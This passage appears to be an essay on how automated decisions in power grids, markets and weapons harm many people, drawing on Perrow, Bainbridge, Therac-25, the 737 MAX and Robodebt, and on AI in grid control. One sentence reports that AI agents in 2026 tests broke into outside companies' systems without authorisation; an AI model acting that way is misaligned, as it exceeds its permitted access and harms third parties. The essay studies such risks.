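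One objection to adding safeguards is that each may be another automatic system that can fail, and many past failures support it. The relays that spread the 2003 blackout were safeguards, as were the counters in Virginia's data centres and China's stock market circuit breaker. In July 2024 a faulty update to security software from the company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Breeden cited this as a case in which protective work caused the disruption.

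Whether a safeguard is worth having depends on how often it helps and how often it misfires. Suppose faults occur *f* times a year and each costs *H*, and the safeguard prevents a share *q* of that cost. It also misfires *m* times a year, at a cost of *C* each time. It is worth having if

*fqH* > *mC*

If a broker expected a loss like Knight's once in 20 years, and an automatic stop prevented 90 per cent of it, the stop would save about 21 million dollars a year. If each false stop cost 100,000 dollars, there could be about 200 a year before they cost more than the stop saved.

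The harm from a false alarm is harder to calculate when many safeguards act together. A data centre that switches to batteries unnecessarily suffers almost no harm itself, but the harm to the grid depends on how many other sites switch at the same moment. A market-wide kill switch would need to be far more reliable than a switch at one firm, because one false alarm would stop every firm at once.

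Stopping is also not always safe. A trading program that stops by mistake usually misses some trades, but a power plant that disconnects by mistake puts more load on the others, and a warship may be lost if its gun mistakenly does not fire.

Some of the most promising limits reduce what machines do automatically instead of adding another machine. A ride-through rule keeps equipment from disconnecting during some periods of abnormal voltage, narrower firing criteria reduce the cases in which a defensive system launches a missile, and a smaller search area restricts where a drone can look for targets. These limits have drawbacks, since equipment must endure more abnormal voltage and an incoming missile of an unexpected type might get through. But they cannot set off a new chain of automatic responses, as another relay or kill switch could.

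When a new device is unavoidable, engineers can test it together with the ones already installed. Simulating Virginia's line controls and data-centre counters together, with a fault that did not clear, could have revealed the 2024 problem in advance. In its May alert, NERC asks grid planners to study this kind of simultaneous loss of load, but they can do this only if data-centre operators disclose their settings.

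## Whether machine decisions harm many people first in these domains, and why

Blackouts, market crashes and mistaken launches by air defences suggest an argument that machine decisions harm many people in these domains before they do so anywhere else:

1. A computer can injure people directly only where it has the authority to act.
2. Grids, markets and air defence gave computers that authority early, because events there happen too fast for people.
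3. In these domains one act can reach many people, either because the equipment is connected or because the act is lethal.
4. Harm to many people therefore appears there first.

The claim that machine decisions will harm many people first in power grids, financial markets and weapons is too strong, though its premises are mostly right. Software in a radiation machine had killed patients by 1986, and flight software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In Australia, a slow welfare program wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

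### Authority and speed

The claim that a computer needs authority to injure people directly is almost true by definition, but it leaves out indirect harm. Software that only recommends targets can still contribute to deaths if people approve its recommendations without checking them. The argument should also refer to what a computer is able to do, whether or not anyone has allowed it. During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of outside companies that had not authorised them to do anything, which is early harm outside grids, markets and weapons.

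The need for speed explains well why grids and air defence were automated early, since a short circuit or a missile leaves people no time to respond. It explains markets less well, because nobody needs to sell a pension fund's shares within a millisecond. Trading became too fast for people largely because traders bought faster computers to beat each other. Exchanges can therefore make rules that slow trading down, an option grid operators don't have with a short circuit.

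The need for speed also led engineers to automate many things outside these domains. A car's airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash. American regulators attribute more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, although they credit airbags with saving tens of thousands of lives. An airbag acts as early and as independently as a protection relay, but it can hurt only the people in one car. Any difference between cars and grids or markets must therefore be that a single act in a grid or market reaches more people.

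### Perrow's normal accidents

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of how small failures spread. His book *Normal Accidents* describes two properties that make a system vulnerable. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. This is more likely when one component serves several others, when there are feedback loops, or when operators see only indirect measurements. The second is tight coupling, meaning that there is little slack. Steps must follow quickly in a fixed order, and the only safeguards are those that designers built in.

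A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand its failure even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can teach an absent lecturer's class. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is both complex and tightly coupled.

Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four separately. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor's core melted. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are an unavoidable property of the system, even if they are rare.

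Power grids and markets fit this description. In a grid, a relay's measurement can have several causes, and supply has to match demand at every moment. Perrow later added global financial markets and space-based missile defences to his list of risky systems. The British economist John Kay argues that trading between financial institutions has multiplied the interactions in finance, while shorter timescales and smaller capital buffers have tightened the coupling. He recommends shorter, simpler chains of institutions that can each absorb their own losses.

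Perrow also describes a dilemma about who should decide. Fast failures call for central decisions, because only the top of an organisation sees the whole system, but unexpected interactions call for local ones, because only the people nearby can work out what is happening. A grid relay has neither advantage, because it acts locally without a view of the whole grid and nobody on the spot interprets its measurement.

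However, few of the blackouts and market crashes are normal accidents in Perrow's strict sense. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he reserves the term for accidents that happen even though everyone tries very hard to be safe, which excludes the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima. He considers most accidents preventable failures of a component. The North American blackout of 2003 began with overgrown trees, and Knight Capital's losses began with an installation that nobody checked, so neither qualifies. The loss of data-centre demand in Virginia in 2024 comes closer, because nobody had been careless, but it did little harm. Tight coupling therefore explains how far these failures spread better than complexity explains why they began.

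The theory also covers only harm that spreads through connections, but a missile can kill everyone aboard an aircraft without a chain of failures. The claim that one act harms many people thus combines two mechanisms, and a power company and an air force would need different measures to prevent the harm.

Failures do not always spread through connected systems. Before 2000, many people feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail together at the turn of the century. Perrow notes that many failures occurred but stayed isolated, partly because people had repaired so much beforehand. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

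### The reply from high-reliability researchers

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed with Perrow about whether such accidents are unavoidable. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. These organisations trained constantly, kept spare staff and equipment, and treated small errors as warnings. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank.

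If the Berkeley group is right, a complex and tightly coupled system can be safe as long as people run it well. Civil aviation supports this. Perrow acknowledges that its accident rate has fallen and that commercial flying is about as safe as anything risky can be. In 2012 Mazur and Metcalfe compared three American power grids of different sizes and found no relationship between size and reliability, although Perrow's theory suggests that a larger, more integrated grid has more to lose from a rare catastrophe. But their data covered only 2007 to 2010, which left out the 2003 blackout and is a short period for studying rare events.

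The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons, and Perrow's explained them better. Training was often ineffective, and the organisations' own interests stopped them learning from mistakes. Sagan also argued that extra safety devices can do more harm than good, as several of the safeguards in grids and markets did.

This dispute is hard to settle because both sides expect major accidents to be rare, so ten years without one would fit either theory. For fast machines, the Berkeley group's advice is most useful before anything goes wrong. A well-run utility has time to cut back its trees and test its relays together beforehand, but the tenth of a second before a relay acts is too short to pass the decision to its most knowledgeable engineer.

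### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the people who supervise automatic systems often cannot rescue them. She pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate. These usually include the hardest one, taking over when something unusual happens.

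When a machine does the routine work, operators lose the skills they need to take over from it, and they lose track of the plant's current state. Operators who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

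Watching the machine more closely does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Twenty years after Bainbridge wrote, the alarm in the Ohio control room failed and nobody there noticed.

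If a computer decides faster than a person can, and uses more information, the person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. Bainbridge calls such checking "an impossible task". For failures that develop within a few seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant.

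Bainbridge's last irony is that systems that rarely need help may require the most training, because their operators get the least practice. Patriot crews in 2003 had a highly automated system but less training than before. Bainbridge drew her examples mainly from industrial plants and aircraft, and nothing in her account is specific to grids, markets or weapons. Her work helps explain why automation fails badly, but it does not show that it fails first in these domains.

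### Flash crashes and accidental war

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military autonomy, compares accidental military escalation to flash crashes in financial markets. If two hostile countries each deployed armed drones near a border, running software the other side had never seen, one drone could mistake a turn for an attack and fire. The other side's drones would return fire, and a battle could develop before either government knew about it. Undark's *Forget Killer Robots*, which includes an interview with Scharre, makes the same comparison and warns that the consequences could be far deadlier than in a market.

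The mathematics of a market crash also applies to exchanges of fire between automated weapons. If each shot triggers an average of *k* further shots, the exchange dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when *k* is above 1. Neither side can calculate *k* in advance, because it depends on both sides' software, which each keeps secret.

Scharre notes that war, unlike a market, has no referee. An exchange can pause trading and cancel the worst trades, but nobody can halt two armies at once or undo the deaths. Prices also tend to recover when buyers notice a bargain, but a government that has lost soldiers may make things worse by retaliating, even if the first shot was a machine's mistake.

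Other differences make a runaway exchange less likely than a flash crash. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, whereas weapons run out of ammunition, have a limited range and take time to reach their targets. Many automatic weapons fire only at incoming missiles. Shooting down a missile gives the other side's defences nothing to shoot at, so two purely defensive systems would have a *k* near zero.

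People can also interrupt the sequence if the machine only warns them. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American nuclear missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. No battle is known to have started the way Scharre describes, so the comparison identifies a danger but provides no evidence of how likely it is.

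### Three cases from other fields

Between June 1985 and January 1987, software faults caused the Therac-25, a Canadian machine that treated cancer with radiation, to give six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. The machine could aim a weak electron beam directly at a patient, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. If the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the software could fire the strong beam without the target in place. An earlier model had separate hardware that blocked the beam in this state, but the manufacturer left it out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Staff had become used to error messages that turned out to be harmless, and one operator responded to such a message by giving the patient a second dose.

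The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018, a false reading led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. A false reading also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and that crash killed 157 people.

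Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. Pilots could intervene, as the previous crew of the Lion Air aircraft did when they met the same fault and switched off the motor that MCAS used. But they had a third, off-duty pilot in the cockpit who had time to think.

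Australia's automated welfare debts, known as Robodebt, came from a faulty calculation, not from speed. From 2015 to 2019 the government used a program to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The program divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The program would count her as earning 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had reported earning nothing, and the government could demand her benefits back.

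Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year. At its peak, the automated system started about 20,000 a week, and people who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from several years earlier. A later court settlement covered about 433,000 people and at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars of unlawful debts. A royal commission heard about people who had killed themselves after receiving demands. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averages was probably unlawful, but officials let it continue for years.

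Robodebt harmed many people by applying the same bad rule to one record after another. Neither mechanism in the original argument was involved, since the debts did not set each other off and no single demand affected more than one person or household. Repetition is therefore a third way for machine decisions to harm many people, and it works as well in a slow system as in a fast one.

### What "first" can mean

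The answer depends partly on whether machines other than computers count. On 9 November 1965, an electromechanical relay near Niagara Falls, set too low for the load on its line, disconnected the line and started a cascade that cut off power to about 30 million people. If such relays count, grids harmed many people long before the Therac-25. Landmines, which don't need a computer either, came even earlier.

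| Case | When | Known harm | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout in north-eastern North America | 1965 | About 30 million people without power | Connection |
| Therac-25 | 1985–1987 | Six overdoses, at least three deaths | One patient at a time |
| AT&T telephone failure | 1990 | About half of long-distance calls failed for nine hours | Connection |
| Australian welfare debts | 2015–2019 | About 433,000 people | Repetition |
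| Boeing 737 MAX | 2018–2019 | 346 deaths | Two aircraft |

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, killed people before any of the air-defence computers discussed here did. The 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, more than the confirmed death toll of any blackout, market crash or mistaken launch in which an automatic action was clearly necessary for the harm. The estimated excess deaths after the blackouts in New York and Spain are also lower than 346 in each case.

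Grid failures affect the most people at once, but other networks can fail in the same way. On 15 January 1990 a telephone switch at the American company AT&T restarted after a minor fault. The messages it sent when it returned to service triggered a software error in neighbouring switches, which restarted too and spread the problem to all 114 switches in the long-distance network. The WannaCry worm, which North Korea allegedly released in 2017, infected computers in dozens of countries. Undark reports that it blocked access to computers in British hospitals, some of which turned away patients or diverted ambulances. People released the worm deliberately, but there is no sign that anyone targeted those particular hospitals.

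These counterexamples do not refute a narrower claim. When a computer acts faster than people can intervene, and its acts affect many connected machines or release lethal force, one wrong act can harm many people before anyone can stop it. Grids, markets and air defence met these conditions early. This does not mean that they were the first places where machines harmed people, or that slower systems are safer. The claim also applies outside these domains. AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, says that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but that only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

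### Whether these accidents are only easier to see

Some domains may look worse because people investigate them more. Suppose one industry has 10 serious accidents and investigators publish reports on 9, while another has 100 and investigators publish reports on 5. A count of published reports would make the first industry look almost twice as dangerous, although it had a tenth as many accidents.

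Blackouts and air crashes normally lead to official inquiries because they are sudden, visible and expensive. But a wrong welfare demand looks like a private dispute, and Australia's royal commission into the automated debt scheme known as Robodebt reported only in 2023, about eight years after the scheme began. Hospitals using the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine each saw only their own cases, and the manufacturer at first told them that the machine could not have caused an overdose.

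Perrow adds that investigators study sites that have had an accident but seldom study similar sites that have not. If they find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, even if many other plants with both run safely. The missing cause may be a condition C that nobody looked for. He also observes that investigators usually have a stake in what they find. It is cheaper to blame an operator than to redesign a plant, so the published findings can understate the machine's role.

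Armies can classify their inquiries into mistaken attacks, so the real number of these attacks could be well above the known one. The information available on financial markets falls between that on weapons and that on power grids, since market regulators publish some detailed reports but lack data on which algorithms many traders use.

A power grid failure can affect more people at once than a radiation machine can, and a blackout that leaves 50 million people without electricity is obvious without an inquiry. Better investigation therefore can't be the only reason grids appear to affect more people. But because some domains are investigated better than others, any ranking of them by number of accidents is unreliable, especially when the comparison includes a slow system whose victims don't know about each other.

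### From written rules to learned systems

Fixed-rule machines have caused blackouts and crashes, and people often also infer that AI systems with the same authority will do the same or worse. Most of the evidence comes from fixed rules, so the inference depends on which parts of it still apply when engineers replace a written rule with a trained model.

Expected harm has two parts:

expected harm = number of wrong acts × average harm from each

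The record of fixed-rule systems is a fairly good guide to how harm from AI decisions would spread. If a power plant disconnects, the other plants have to carry its load whether a relay or a neural network made the decision, and a supervisor is too slow to stop either one. Like fixed-rule systems with the same trigger, AI agents built on one model or working under the same risk limits may all respond to the same event.

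The record does not reliably show the number of wrong acts. Engineers can read a relay's settings. If it should trip above 110 per cent of normal voltage, they can test a few values around that limit and assume that it will also trip at 115 and 120 per cent. A learned system has no written limit to test around, and a small change in its input can change its response unexpectedly.

Testing can still put an upper bound on its error rate. If the system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without an error is

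(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system makes an error in a proportion *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without an error falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without an error, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the system is wrong less than about once in 1,000 cases. If it makes a million decisions a day, it could still make up to about 1,000 mistakes a day. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use, and tests are least likely to include rare emergencies.

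Reproducing an accident is also harder when a learned system is involved. After the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, investigators could simulate the grid with different settings. They could do something similar with a learned system if its owner had kept the exact model and all its inputs. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. Without those records, investigators might know which action caused a blackout but not how to prevent the next one.

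Some of the differences favour learned systems. A model trained on measurements from the whole region might tell a heavy load from a distant short circuit better than a relay can. A language model could also flag an order to sell 189 billion dollars of shares as nonsensical and prompt the trader to check it. Tests would have to establish whether such systems make fewer mistakes overall, since accidents caused by relays cannot. Those accidents do show how much damage a mistake could do if the tests missed it.

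### Advice and control in today's grids

Most of the publicly described AI in power grids gives advice, while devices that follow fixed rules still make the split-second decisions. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, says in *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid* that many parts of the grid already respond to disruptions without immediate human intervention, for example by diverting power or triggering protection devices. The laboratory also describes its own AI agents, which help people set up and run planning studies. Human experts still check the results and approve decisions.

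On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. They must also report twice a year and state which kind of model they use, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission is concerned about fabricated output, wrong configurations, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

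The regulator and the utilities have so far named mostly advisory uses. Utilities predict outages and electricity demand, and Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, looks for equipment that may be about to fail. The New York Power Authority analyses drone images to manage trees near its lines. This could prevent the kind of fault that started the 2003 blackout, without giving a computer control of the grid.

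The commission's definition of AI covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so an inventory could list a program that forecasts demand beside one that switches equipment. Whether a system only forecasts or can also switch equipment matters more to the risk than the type of model it uses. A useful inventory would include what each system can do without approval, how quickly it acts and who can stop it.

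ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as a way to give the Texas grid's operators real-time recommendations that help them decide faster. California's grid operator began testing generative AI in 2025, starting with outage management, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025).

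The US government's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, is paying for more ambitious tools. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year, $14.2 million project to simulate what happens when new customers connect to the grid. The goal is to run a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second. Arizona State University leads another project, which ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) describes as a planning tool.

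Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* is closer to the work of a control room. It is a group of AI agents that run grid simulations and explain the results to an operator in ordinary language. Its designers take all the numbers from established engineering software, because a language model might invent them. In their tests on standard grid models, it consistently produced correct results. They describe it as a "co-pilot" that does not replace operators.

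The boundary between advice and control is less clear in some other uses. Utility Dive reports that utilities already use deep learning for demand response, which cuts customers' electricity use at busy times, and for combining many small power sources. Either can involve switching equipment automatically. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that Genesis also funds tools to manage grid operations. The National Laboratory of the Rockies lists "predictive online control" among the possible uses of generative AI.

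Software that only advises operators can also end up making the decisions, without being changed, if operators have too little time to check its advice. The U.S. Department of Energy wants to use AI to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster, which would cut a one-hour decision to between 36 seconds and three minutes. If that includes the operator's own check, she may have time to read the recommendation but not to verify it.
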